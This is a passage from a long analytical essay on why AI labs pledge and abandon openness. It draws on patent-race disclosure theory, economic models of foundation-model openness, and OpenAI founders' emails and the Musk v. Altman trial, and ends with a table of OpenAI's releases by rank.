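None of these experiments reproduces a race between companies, and the differences bias the results in different directions. Small stakes probably make people more likely to keep the rules they chose. The largest harvest bonus in Weidinger and colleagues' first study was £1.50, while a company may have billions of dollars at stake. But the same participants chose anonymously, which may have made them less likely to keep their rules because, unlike an AI company, they had no reputation to protect.

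The lack of rivalry among harvesters matters more. A harvester who helps the worst off gives up part of her bonus, but nobody can use that help to force her out of the game. A lab that publishes its best method may lose its lead to a competitor that publishes nothing. People who are willing to give up a fixed amount to help others may be much less willing when helping could make them lose the whole contest.

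In an experiment closer to the case of AI labs, teams would compete over many rounds for one large prize, and each discovery would speed up any team that had it. Some teams would decide whether to pledge openness before they had any sign of their ability, and others after they had seen the rankings. Nobody would force teams to keep their pledges, but a team that broke one would face a known penalty, which the researchers would vary from session to session. In some sessions a pledge would bind only the team that made it, and in others it would take effect only if every team signed.

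Some teams would also need to rise in the rankings and others fall partway through the experiment. If position drives openness, teams that fall behind should start sharing again. The researchers would record each team's private discussions, because otherwise a team that planned from the start to break its pledge could look the same as one that came to regret making it. A purely selfish leader breaks its pledge whenever it would lose more by keeping it than by taking the penalty, so the share of leaders who kept their pledges when the penalty was low would show how many teams valued the promise for its own sake.

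## When disclosure pays a trailing company and when it pays a leader

A lab that is certain to trail gains more from a pledge of openness than a lab that is unsure of its rank. Strategic disclosure, which means publishing valuable knowledge to improve one's own position against rivals, can explain this difference, while uncertainty cannot. Lawyers and economists studied strategic disclosure in patent races before others applied it to AI, and they found reasons for both leaders and laggards to publish.

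### Publishing to spoil a patent

An invention can be patented only if it is new and not obvious given what the public already knows, which lawyers call the prior art. A firm that publishes its research adds to the prior art, so even a partial result can narrow or block a rival's patent. *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System* (Lichtman, Baker and Kraus, 2000) explains when a firm would want to publish for this reason.

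In their game, two firms invest in a first stage of research, decide whether to publish, and then invest again. Neither can see how far the other has got. The patent is worth x if nobody publishes, and a smaller amount, αx, if somebody does. But publishing also opens up a market in products that the patent no longer covers, where each firm expects to earn v. If p is the laggard's chance of overtaking the leader, the laggard publishes when

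v > p(1 − α)x

The left side is the laggard's certain gain from publishing, and the right side is its expected loss, because the patent it makes less valuable might have been its own. Suppose the patent is worth 100, publishing cuts its value to 60, and the unpatented market would bring the laggard 10. The laggard then publishes only if its chance of overtaking is below 25%. Under the game's assumptions, a laggard with a better than even chance of overtaking never publishes.

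Lichtman and colleagues doubted that American laggards would often publish to block a leader's patent. At the time, US law favoured the first firm to invent over the first to apply. Once the leader had fully conceived the invention, it still had a year after a laggard's publication to apply for the patent. Publishing before that point could hurt the leader more, but the laggard might still win the patent itself at that stage.

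Leaders can gain from publishing too, because it can drive laggards out of the race. In one of the article's examples, each firm must spend 35 to continue, the patent is worth 100, and the leader has a 60% chance of winning. The leader expects a net gain of 25 and the laggard a net gain of 5. If the leader publishes some of its work, the value of the patent falls to 70 and the laggard's chance of winning rises from 40% to 45%. The laggard would then spend 35 to win about 32 on average, so it quits, and the leader's net gain rises to 35. Publishing is a gamble, though, because the leader's expected gain would fall to 3.5 if the laggard stayed in the race.

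A leader may also publish to show how far ahead it is. In a second example, a laggard believes it has a 60% chance of winning when its real chance is 20%. If the leader's disclosure corrects this mistake, the laggard quits and the leader's expected gain rises from 45 to 50.

Baker and Mezzetti (2005), in *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race*, add a motive for firms that still want the patent themselves. Publishing adds to public knowledge, so an invention must be better to qualify for a patent, and the race takes longer. According to Baker, Lichtman and Mezzetti (2000), in *Disclosure And Investment As Strategies In The Patent Race*, a longer race can help a trailing firm by giving it more time to catch up, but it also costs more, which may discourage the trailing firm and so help the leader. In these theories, publishing does not reveal whether a firm is ahead.

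### What firms did when the law changed

In 2013 the United States began awarding patents to the first inventor to apply. Another firm's publication could now block a leader's patent if it appeared any time before the leader applied, so trailing firms had more time to publish. Valentine, Zhang and Zheng (2025), in *Strategic Scientific Disclosure*, found that firms responded by publishing more scientific papers in the areas where they lagged.

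Valentine and colleagues compared each firm's lagging areas with its other areas and with those of rivals, using data from 2008 to 2015. They found that the rise in publishing was concentrated among firms short of money and was stronger in more competitive areas. Patent examiners also began to reject more of the rivals' applications as obvious or not new, which suggests that the tactic worked at least some of the time.

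Comparing areas within one firm is useful because a general commitment to open science should not raise publishing only where the firm lags. The measure of lagging is less helpful, because it counts a firm as lagging in any area that makes up an unusually small share of its own patents. IBM lags in aircraft by this measure, since aircraft patents make up 0.004% of its portfolio, compared with 9.4% of Boeing's. But IBM may have little reason to keep aircraft research secret because it doesn't sell aircraft. The results held under other measures of lagging. With AI companies, it is also hard to separate the effect of a lab's rank from the effect of how it makes money, because the two often change together.

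There is also some evidence that publications by leaders discourage rivals. Valentine and colleagues cite Zhang's 2024 study of drug companies that disclosed clinical trial results. Rivals became less likely to start trials in the same area when the disclosing company was a leader there, and more likely to when it was a laggard.

### From a patentable idea to a model

A leading lab with a closed model protects it mainly by keeping the weights on its own computers. Another lab's release harms the leader by giving customers a free alternative, but it cannot remove that protection the way publishing an invention can block a rival's patent.

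Suppose a business values a year's use of the leader's model at 10 and the second-best model at 7, and the second lab charges 4. The business would gain 3 by choosing the second model, so the leader can charge up to 7. If the second lab gives its weights away and running them costs the business 1, the business would gain 6 from the free model, and the leader can charge only 4. But if the business values the free model at only 2, the leader can charge 9. A trailing lab can therefore push down the leader's price only if it is fairly close behind.

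A lab's hopes of overtaking also matter less than they do in a patent race. A laggard that publishes to block a patent permanently gives up its own chance at it, whereas a lab that releases this year's model can keep next year's closed. The lab can't take back downloaded weights, but they lose value as better models appear. So a trailing lab that expects to lead soon may still open its current model, even though Lichtman and colleagues' condition would often rule out disclosure by a firm in that position in a patent race.

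A lab's rank also affects who learns from its release. A leader has little to learn from a weaker model, so a trailing lab's release mostly helps the labs behind it. A leader's release helps every other lab catch up. How much other labs learn depends on what the releasing lab discloses besides the weights.

### Developers, staff and standards

Open weights attract outside developers, who adapt the model and sometimes improve it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* cites a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's open-weight models. Alibaba charges customers to run Qwen on its cloud service, so some of this activity can earn it money. A trailing lab probably needs outside developers' help more than a leader does, since developers have reasons besides open weights to use the best model.

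Openness can also help a company hire. Lichtman and colleagues note that articles and talks improve researchers' résumés, so permission to publish is a job benefit. A review in *The field factor* of why firms publish research also lists attracting and keeping scientific staff as a reason. This motive applies whether a lab leads or trails, but a young lab that can't match its rivals' salaries has particular reason to offer openness. The motive is consistent with both a sincere early pledge and a plan to end the openness once the staff have arrived.

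A company may also release technology hoping it will become a standard. If many developers write tools for one model family, other developers have a reason to choose it too. The company can then sell related services, and its rivals have less control over the technology that the company's own products depend on.

Netscape had several of these motives when it released the source code of its web browser. It had dominated the browser market until Microsoft began giving away Internet Explorer and bundling it with Windows. In January 1998, with its share falling, Netscape made its browser free and announced that it would publish the source code, which it did in March. It hoped that outside programmers would improve the browser. It also sold server software and ran a popular website, and both would suffer if Microsoft controlled how people reached the web.

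Netscape kept its code closed while it dominated the market and opened it when it was losing its lead, as the trailing account predicts. It probably still had more users than Microsoft, so a company may open its code because it expects to fall behind. But Netscape's source of income had also changed, since a free rival had made browsers hard to sell. The release did not stop its decline. AOL agreed to buy Netscape in November 1998, and Internet Explorer later took most of the market. Firefox, the best-known browser from the project, did not appear until 2004.

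### When an incumbent chooses full openness

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* analyses an incumbent developer that expects a competitor. A deployer, such as the maker of a coding tool, buys access to the developer's model and adapts it for its own users. In the second of two periods, an entrant offers an equally capable model at a low fee, and the deployer decides whether to switch.

In the first period, the incumbent chooses a high or low fee and a level of openness, η. Openness includes documentation, tools and licence terms as well as access to weights. Greater openness makes the incumbent's model easier to adapt, so the deployer uses it more and pays more in fees. But the deployer can reuse some of what it learns from public material to adapt the entrant's model.

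The deployer also gains experience that helps only with the incumbent's model. Let Q be the effort it puts into adapting that model in the first period, and k the strength of this model-specific learning. The deployer stays with the incumbent if

kQ ≥ η

In other words, its experience must be worth at least as much as the help that openness gives the entrant. The incumbent then has three strategies to choose from:

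- **Harvest:** It charges the high fee, opens fully and loses the deployer in the second period.
- **Defend:** It charges the high fee but limits openness enough to keep the deployer.
- **Dominate:** It charges the low fee, so the deployer uses the model more and gains more experience. The incumbent can then be more open than under Defend and still keep the deployer.

The table applies the paper's formulas to one of its examples, in which the deployer earns 5 per unit of use, the possible fees are 2.5 and 0.5, and full openness is 1.5.

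| Strength of learning (k) | Profit from Harvest | Profit from Defend | Profit from Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.81 | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.50 (Harvest) |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | 7.92 | 7.16 | 0.33 (Defend) |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | 9.00 | 1.29 (Dominate) |

As learning gets stronger, the incumbent's best level of openness falls and then rises. When learning is weak, keeping the deployer would cost too much, so the incumbent opens fully and earns what it can immediately. When the strength of learning, k, reaches about 0.19, keeping the deployer becomes worthwhile and openness drops from 1.5 to 0.32. Openness then climbs slowly to 0.42 before jumping to 1.14 at a k of about 0.24, where the incumbent switches to the low fee.

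An established company may therefore choose full openness out of self-interest, which counts against a simple rule that leaders withhold information. But it does so only when it is prepared to lose the customer, and it holds something back even under Dominate.

The incumbent is also a leader only because it arrived first, since the two models are equally capable. If its model were better, that might help it keep the deployer, which would let it be more open. But openness might also give away its technical advantage, which would be a reason to be less open. We cannot tell from the theory which effect is larger.

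The paper also considers a law that requires full openness, and a binding pledge would have much the same effect. When k is 0.10, the pledge doesn't reduce the incumbent's profit, because the incumbent would open fully anyway. When k is 0.25, the pledge cuts that profit from 9.00 to 7.81. Founders are unlikely to know how dependent customers will become on one model family, so they may regret a pledge for reasons unrelated to their technical rank.

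Keeping the pledge might not help customers much either. When k is 0.25, an incumbent that must open fully can no longer keep the deployer, so it raises its first-period fee from 0.5 to 2.5. The deployer's effort in that period falls from 5.14 to 3.13, even though the model is more open. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* calls this an openness trap if the loss outweighs what the deployer and its users later gain from a more adaptable rival. The trap can disappear if the deployer can take its experience to another model.

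### Why a developer may open partway

Developers can also release only part of a model. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer that can choose any level of openness from 0 to 1. A second firm, the specialist, then improves the model for a particular use, and the two share the revenue.

Openness makes the specialist's improvements cheaper, moves the cost of running the model from the developer to the specialist, and can give the developer a better reputation. In return, the developer gives up some fee income and pays to document and release the model.

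Qiu and colleagues found that, without regulation, developers of stronger models generally prefer to keep them closed, while developers of weaker models may partly open theirs. A weak model earns little until somebody improves it, whereas a strong one can sell without that help.

In the formulas, whether the developer gains by opening its model depends on the model's initial performance. Suppose the two firms split revenue from a closed model equally, and hosting costs and reputational gains are both 0.1. If the developer makes its model half open, the specialist raises the model's performance by 0.175, whatever its initial performance. This is a large improvement for a model that starts at 0.05, and the developer earns 0.031 instead of the 0.020 it would earn by staying almost closed. The same improvement is minor for a model that starts at 1, and the developer would earn 0.40 by staying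 almost closed but lose 0.21 by opening halfway.

Qiu and colleagues argue that the theory matches how companies release models, citing Google's practice of offering weaker open models alongside stronger closed ones. But their game measures performance in absolute terms. If absolute performance also determined releases over time, developers would stop releasing their models openly as the models improved, whatever the developers' rank. OpenAI's open release of gpt-oss-120b, which was stronger than the closed GPT-4, is a counterexample. The theory fits that case better if "performance" means how well a model can sell against the alternatives available at the time.

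Qiu and colleagues model only one developer and leave competition between several to future work, so neither of these two theories of AI openness covers a race between labs of different strength. The idea that a lab becomes less open because it has moved ahead rests more on the patent models and on general reasoning about competition.

### Openness and the danger of a close race

A leader might also stop publishing because it fears making the race more dangerous. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) warned that sharing source code, scientific results and possibly information about capabilities could tighten competition around the time advanced AI arrives. The winner might then be unable to use any safety method that slowed it down. This fits the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks.

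Under this argument, a safety-minded leader has the same reason as a selfish one to stop sharing its work, since both want to protect the lead. A trailing lab's release is less of a concern because it does not directly reduce the leader's advantage over the runner-up. A lab that sincerely feared a close race might therefore share its work while behind and stop when ahead, just as a lab concerned only with profit would.

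When a leading lab cites safety as its reason for closing its code, its other publications may help show whether that is the real motive. Bostrom considered openness about safety measures and goals plausibly beneficial both for people alive today and for future generations. A leader worried about danger should therefore close its code but keep publishing its safety methods. If it stops publishing those too, safety is a less convincing explanation, unless the methods reveal how to build the model. Continuing to publish them is weaker evidence of good motives, because the leader may lose very little by doing so.

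### The same release by two labs

Comparing two hypothetical labs that are considering the same release helps separate the effect of rank from that of business model. One lab earns its money by selling access to its model. The other earns its money from advertising and uses AI in its own products, much as Zuckerberg described Meta when he said that selling AI was not its business. The table gives invented gains and losses for each lab when it trails and when it leads.

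| Effect of releasing the weights | Sells access, trails | Sells access, leads | Sells advertising, trails | Sells advertising, leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More developers and recruits | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Cheaper AI for its own products | 0 | 0 | +15 | +15 |
| Lost access fees | −15 | −60 | 0 | 0 |
| Rivals catch up | 0 | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| **Total** | **−5** | **−70** | **+25** | **+5** |

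With these numbers, the lab that sells access stays closed and the lab that sells advertising opens, whether they lead or trail. Rank changes how much each gains or loses, but their choices differ because of their business models. The advertising lab would close after taking the lead only if it lost more than 25 from its rivals' progress. The access lab would open while trailing if it had so few customers that it stood to lose less than 10 in fees.

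If the advertising lab starts selling access while it still trails, releasing the weights could also lose it fees. A loss of 15 would cut its total from +25 to +10, and it would still release them. If it stood to lose more than 25, it would withhold them, even though its rank had not changed. An observer who saw the lab improve its model, start charging for it and withhold the weights in the same month could easily conclude that it had closed because it was catching up. A lab that takes the lead without selling access, or one that already sells access and then falls behind, is more informative because its rank changes while its sales policy stays the same.

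## What OpenAI's founders wrote privately about openness

Private papers can show what a company's founders expected when they made a promise, which release dates seldom do. Many of OpenAI's are now public because of a lawsuit. In 2024 Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, sued the company, Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, accusing them of betraying its founding purpose. OpenAI responded by publishing some of the founders' emails in March 2024 and a longer set, OpenAI (2024), in December. Others came out as court exhibits. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails from both sources in date order.

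OpenAI chose documents to show that Musk had accepted a less open, profit-making company, and Musk chose his to show that the founders had made promises and broken them. A document therefore deserves most weight when it hurts the side that released it, or when the writer had no reader in mind. Many passages are blacked out, and the founders also talked by phone and in person. The absence of a document can still be informative. Musk's lawyers obtained internal files from OpenAI and had good reason to produce any message in which a founder promised permanent openness. The emails they relied on are more guarded than that, although their case rested more on OpenAI's non-profit status than on its openness.

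### Before the announcement

Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk on 25 May 2015 that he thought nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a project whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit, with start-up-like pay for its researchers.

A month later Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and a board of five would decide the unclear cases. He expected an "ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Musk replied that he agreed with all of it. So almost six months before OpenAI made its public promise, at least two founders expected to hold some work back. In November Altman added that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released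 technology that might endanger humanity.

OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015, with an open-ended promise about publishing and patents. In their emails about the announcement, the founders focused on hiring. Musk told Altman three days before, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." Brockman wanted a message that would appeal to the researchers they hoped to recruit. He thought the best way to become a leading research institution was to enter the field as a neutral group, keen to collaborate widely.

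The founders also knew that they were behind. Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, to avoid sounding hopeless compared with Google and Facebook. On launch day he told the staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin", but that he liked the odds. Altman had heard that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was about to make large counteroffers to everyone OpenAI had hired.

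OpenAI could not match competing offers. In February 2016 Brockman reported that it was offering new researchers $175,000 in salary and $125,000 in bonus. One scientist he hoped to hire was earning $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock each year at Google. OpenAI could offer freedom to publish as a benefit instead, much as Lichtman and colleagues described for firms in general.

The founders could have sincerely believed in openness and also used it to recruit. In his June plan, Altman told Musk that he wanted AI to give power to individuals on principle, because a future in which many people held that power seemed the safest. The email was private, so he had little need to impress the public, but he needed to impress Musk because he was asking for his support.

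### Three weeks after the launch

The most direct evidence is a message sent to Musk on 2 January 2016 by someone whose name is redacted in the court copy. The writer said that Musk and others at OpenAI had been praising open-source AI in interviews. The writer warned that openness would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous, and linked to a blog post on the subject. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, a researcher who had left Google to help found OpenAI.

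Sutskever answered within the hour. He considered a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves too fast for anyone to correct mistakes. He argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that as AI came closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

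At least one founder, Sutskever, expected OpenAI to become less open and justified its current openness as a way to attract hires. The published thread contains no reply from Altman or Brockman, and Musk's one-word reply may not have endorsed everything in the email. Sutskever wrote it three weeks after OpenAI was announced, so it does not prove that he held this view at the time of the announcement, although Altman's plan from the previous June suggests a similar view.

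Sutskever wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open "as we get closer to building AI" and did not mention whether it would be leading or trailing. The "we" could mean OpenAI or the whole field. If he meant the field, then by his reasoning OpenAI should have become less open even while trailing. If he meant OpenAI, it would probably have been near the front by then, and an outsider could not have told whether it was becoming less open for safety or to compete.

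Brockman was willing to tell a journalist that OpenAI's openness might end. In March 2016 a fact checker from Wired magazine asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. In a draft answer that Musk approved, Brockman wrote that giving research away was best in the short term but might not be later, since it could be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. He did not mention recruitment, the reason for openness that Sutskever had given in private.

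The table shows the announcement alongside the founders' other writing about sharing. The wording from the certificate of incorporation comes from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

| Date | Audience | What the founders wrote |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | Musk | They would keep discussing what to open-source and what to hold back |
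| December 2015 | The public | OpenAI would encourage researchers to publish and would share its patents |
| At founding | State authorities | OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" |
| January 2016 | Fellow founders | OpenAI should share less as AI came closer |
| March 2016 | Wired | Giving research away was best for now, but perhaps not later |
| April 2018 | The public | Safety and security concerns would probably reduce publishing |

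Only the announcement contained the promise without an exception or a warning that it might change. It was also the text the founders expected recruits and reporters to read.

### Falling behind Google

By 2017 the founders' main worry was computing power. Sutskever told Musk in June that a laboratory now needed a cluster of machines 10 to 100 times larger than before to stay competitive. In July he estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had around 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that train AI systems, while OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible and thought that human-level AI would take less than $10 billion of hardware. He also wanted OpenAI to have the best results in the field every year and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". Because OpenAI was so far behind and aimed to lead, it had a reason to seek investors regardless of its views on openness.

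That same month Sutskever included in a list of OpenAI's news that DeepMind had got new results using an algorithm OpenAI had published. He seems to have counted this as a success. Six months later Andrej Karpathy used the fact that rivals could build on OpenAI's published work as an argument against openness. Karpathy had been one of OpenAI's first researchers and now worked for Musk's car company, Tesla. On 31 January 2018 he sent Musk a count of papers submitted to a leading AI conference, which showed 83 from Google and 20 to 30 from each of the top universities. Musk told the other founders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google".

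Karpathy then argued that publishing research openly might make things worse, because anyone could quickly copy a published idea but few could match Google's computers, data and engineering. A laboratory that kept publishing but could not seriously compete might be helping Google "for free". Musk passed this on to Sutskever and Brockman and called it "exactly right", but he concluded that OpenAI should join Tesla.

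Karpathy's argument gives a laboratory a reason to stop sharing while it is behind, which reverses the trailing account. A leader learns little from a rival's weaker finished model, but it may gain a great deal from a rival's research idea if the idea works better on bigger computers. A laboratory's rank can therefore affect its decisions about sharing models and methods differently. OpenAI did not follow the advice at once. The Charter that Altman sent Musk two months later described OpenAI as still publishing most of its research.

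Brockman took a different view from Karpathy. In his reply to Musk, he called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool. To keep it, he wrote, researchers had to see OpenAI as a provider of public goods that kept other laboratories open by setting an example. But in the same email he wrote, "We don't encourage paper writing". That may be compatible with the 2015 promise to encourage publishing, which covered blog posts and code as well as papers. Brockman was also explaining away a chart that counted only conference papers. Still, his remark suggests that the promise had little influence on how OpenAI's managers directed its staff, at least on papers.

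### The search for money

The most damaging private writing dates from autumn 2017, when the founders argued over turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. Musk wanted majority ownership and initial control, the others refused, and Altman and Brockman then assured him that they would keep the non-profit. In his personal notes that November, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever really wanted a "b-corp", a for-profit company with a public purpose. He wrote that he could not claim to be committed to the non-profit, because if they converted three months later "then it was a lie". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted the notes in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* of January 2026.

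Brockman wrote these notes for himself, and OpenAI did not want to publish them, so they are better evidence of what he thought than any email to a donor. But they do not show that he planned to stop publishing, because whether a lab is a non-profit does not determine whether it shares its work. Meta, for example, is a for-profit company and gave its models away.

A later contract linked money to secrecy. Microsoft agreed in July 2019 to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. According to the judge's order, it also received an exclusive licence to commercialise one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which the model could not be open source. The need for capital therefore closed one model directly, whether OpenAI was leading or trailing. None of the founders had recently described OpenAI as ahead of Google overall. Brockman thought in January 2018 that OpenAI had produced one of the field's two major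 demonstrations in five years, a program that beat professionals at the video game Dota. Musk, who had since left the board, wrote in December 2018 that without a dramatic change OpenAI had zero chance of being relevant beside Google, and that it needed "billions per year immediately".

In March 2018 Altman sent Microsoft plans for a commercial venture, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about them. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort to gather talent so that OpenAI could build a "closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott was guessing about the donors and had no special knowledge of the founders' intentions, but his surprise is some evidence that a well-informed outsider had believed OpenAI meant to be open.

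### Using openness against a smaller rival

By 2022 OpenAI's leaders were discussing openness in terms of protecting their lead. They were worried about Stability AI, a younger company that released its models openly. On 1 October Altman told the board that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do so before Stability or someone else did. He said this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (quoted in Willison 2026).

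*20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) includes an exchange from the same year between Sutskever and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever feared that OpenAI was treating open source as a sideshow and not going far enough to "really hurt" Stability. Murati wanted OpenAI to set standards for a growing group of developers, which she thought would give it the best long-term chance of keeping its lead and reducing competition. But she objected to rushing out a release within weeks just because Stability was about to open a similar model, writing that this was not in line with her motivations.

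These messages match one of Lichtman and colleagues' results on patent races, in which a leader publishes part of its work so that weaker rivals give up. They count against the idea that openness helps only companies that are behind. GPT-3 was two years old by then, so OpenAI would have given away little of its advantage, while a start-up that hoped to sell a similar model could have lost its market.

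The talk shows that by 2022 at least two of the people who ran OpenAI judged a possible open release partly by the harm it would do to a competitor. Safety may still have mattered to them, since Altman could consistently have believed that a model of GPT-3's strength was harmless and that stronger ones were not. OpenAI did not make the release Altman described, and it published no new open language model until 2025.

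### Which account fits

The trailing account explains the original promise well. The founders knew that Google was ahead and paid more, and Musk, Brockman and Sutskever each linked OpenAI's public message or its openness to hiring. The account explains less well why OpenAI would close. Sutskever expected OpenAI to close as powerful AI got closer, Karpathy saw being behind as a reason to close, and the Microsoft licence closed a model in exchange for money. No founder argues in these emails that OpenAI should be less open because it has taken the lead. But most of the emails predate 2019, and OpenAI had no clear lead to protect at the time.

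Regret explains OpenAI's retreat from openness less well. The founders had some of the uncertainty that this explanation requires, because in 2015 they knew where they stood but not where they would end up. OpenAI's 2023 view that open-sourcing had been unwise also sounded like an admission of a mistake. But Sutskever had said seven years earlier, before openness had done the company much harm, that he did not expect it to keep sharing everything.

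The evidence best fits a planned closure, if "planned" means only "expected". No founder wrote down a date, a level of capability or a rank at which OpenAI would stop sharing. The evidence is weaker for the hidden-plan account's claim of bad faith. Brockman was ready to warn Wired about reduced sharing after three months, and the Charter warned the public in 2018. Sutskever's stated reason for closing was safety, and he might have held that concern sincerely while also valuing openness as a way to recruit.

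This conclusion depends partly on which documents OpenAI and Musk chose to make public. OpenAI published Sutskever's email because its defence was easier if the founders, including Musk, had always expected to become less open. It had no reason to look for emails in which they wrote about openness with more conviction. Musk did, but the best documents he found, as the court file shows, were Altman's plan of June 2015, which did not settle what to share, and Brockman's draft for Wired, which allowed for secrecy later.

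### Two meanings of "open"

When accused of breaking its promise, OpenAI answered that "open" had always meant sharing the benefits. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI argued Musk had accepted this and had agreed that the lab would not always share its science. Brockman's draft for Wired partly supports the claim, because in it he promised to always give away all the benefits of the research, but to give away the research itself only for the time being.

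But the definition is much narrower than what OpenAI told the public in 2015. OpenAI had talked about sharing publications and patents, which are the science itself, and its certificate of incorporation referred to open-sourcing technology. If "open" meant only sharing benefits, it placed almost no limit on what OpenAI could withhold, because a company can close a model and still say it shares the benefits by selling access cheaply or offering some of it free.

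Musk argued that his gifts came with two conditions, that OpenAI stay open source and that it stay a non-profit. In his first lawsuit, he called it a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. Fortune reported that OpenAI called his allegations fictitious, and no contract or gift document sets out the conditions. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* says OpenAI committed itself to letting others use its models, code and research freely, which overstates the commitment. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation said only that the company would "seek to" open-source its technology "when applicable", and in its Charter OpenAI said it expected to publish less.

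Musk's conduct weakened his case. He had written "Yup" to Sutskever and had answered "Sounds fine" when Altman sent him the Charter. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked him about the "Yup", then asked whether his company xAI had open-sourced the advanced versions of its Grok models. "No, but it will," Musk replied, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.

Musk's stronger argument is about why OpenAI closed its models. Sutskever had proposed withholding science that might help someone build an unsafe AI. A person could accept that and still object to OpenAI closing a model so that one company could sell it. Musk objected publicly in September 2020, when news came out that Microsoft had an exclusive licence to GPT-3, writing that this seemed "like the opposite of open".

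### How the trial ended

The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original structure (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). PBS reported that Musk vowed to appeal.

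The decision depended on when Musk learned of the alleged fraud. He had three years to sue from the time he discovered it, or should have discovered it, and he filed the federal case in August 2024. He argued that OpenAI had changed gradually, so he could not have seen the full extent of the change until 2023. The jury found that he knew of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026).

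Gonzalez Rogers had not decided the question of openness before the trial either. In March 2025 she refused to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company and called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, which would have bound OpenAI to a particular purpose. In January 2026 she found a genuine dispute over whether he had attached the open-source and non-profit conditions, and left that question for the trial. The verdict on timing then made an answer unnecessary, so the case did not settle whether OpenAI had broken a promise of openness or whether any such promise was binding.

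The outcome gives some idea of the consequences of breaking such a pledge. Musk could sue because he was a donor. California law also allows the attorney general, trustees and others with a special interest to enforce a charity's purposes, but a researcher or member of the public who merely believed the 2015 announcement would probably have no claim. If a company gradually becomes less open, it is hard to say when the breach began, and the time limit for suing may already be running. The case created legal work for OpenAI and made its founders' private thoughts public, but no court ordered the company to release anything.

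## What OpenAI released as its rank changed

Most of the founders' published emails date from before OpenAI had a lead to protect, but its releases also cover the years when it was ahead. The table lists the main releases alongside OpenAI's standing at the time. Almost every row uses a different measure of standing because no single index covers the whole period.

| Date | What OpenAI released | What it withheld | Reason given | Where it stood |
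|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018 | Papers, software tools, GPT-1's weights | Little that outsiders knew of | None needed | Behind Google in staff and computing power |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 paper and a small version | Full weights, training code, data | Misuse | Record scores on several language tests |
| November 2019 | Full GPT-2 weights | Most of the training data | No strong evidence of misuse | Others had released larger models |
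| June 2020 | Paid access to GPT-3 | Weights | Revenue, running costs, misuse | Ahead of all earlier language models |
| September 2022 | Whisper's weights | Training data | Support for open-source AI | Among the best at transcribing speech |
| March 2023 | Paid access to GPT-4, test scores, a safety report | Weights, size, data, method | Competition and safety | 86% on a broad test, against 71% for the best outside language model |
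| August 2025 | gpt-oss weights | Training data and method | A new open-source strategy | Flagship near the front, gpt-oss well behind it |
| September 2026 | Access to GPT-6 Astra | Weights | Stronger safeguards for a dangerous model | Near the front, with open models close behind |

### The Charter and GPT-2

In its first years OpenAI published papers and gave away tools such as Gym, a 2016 toolkit for training programs by trial and error. It wasn't trying to sell any of this work. Altman recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that "the plan was to put out research papers" and that the company then had no product or business model.

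In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. It attributed the reduction to danger rather than to its rank among AI labs, but did not say how much danger would make it stop publishing. OpenAI also wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to have any influence, so following both parts of the Charter would mean taking the lead and publishing less at about the same time.

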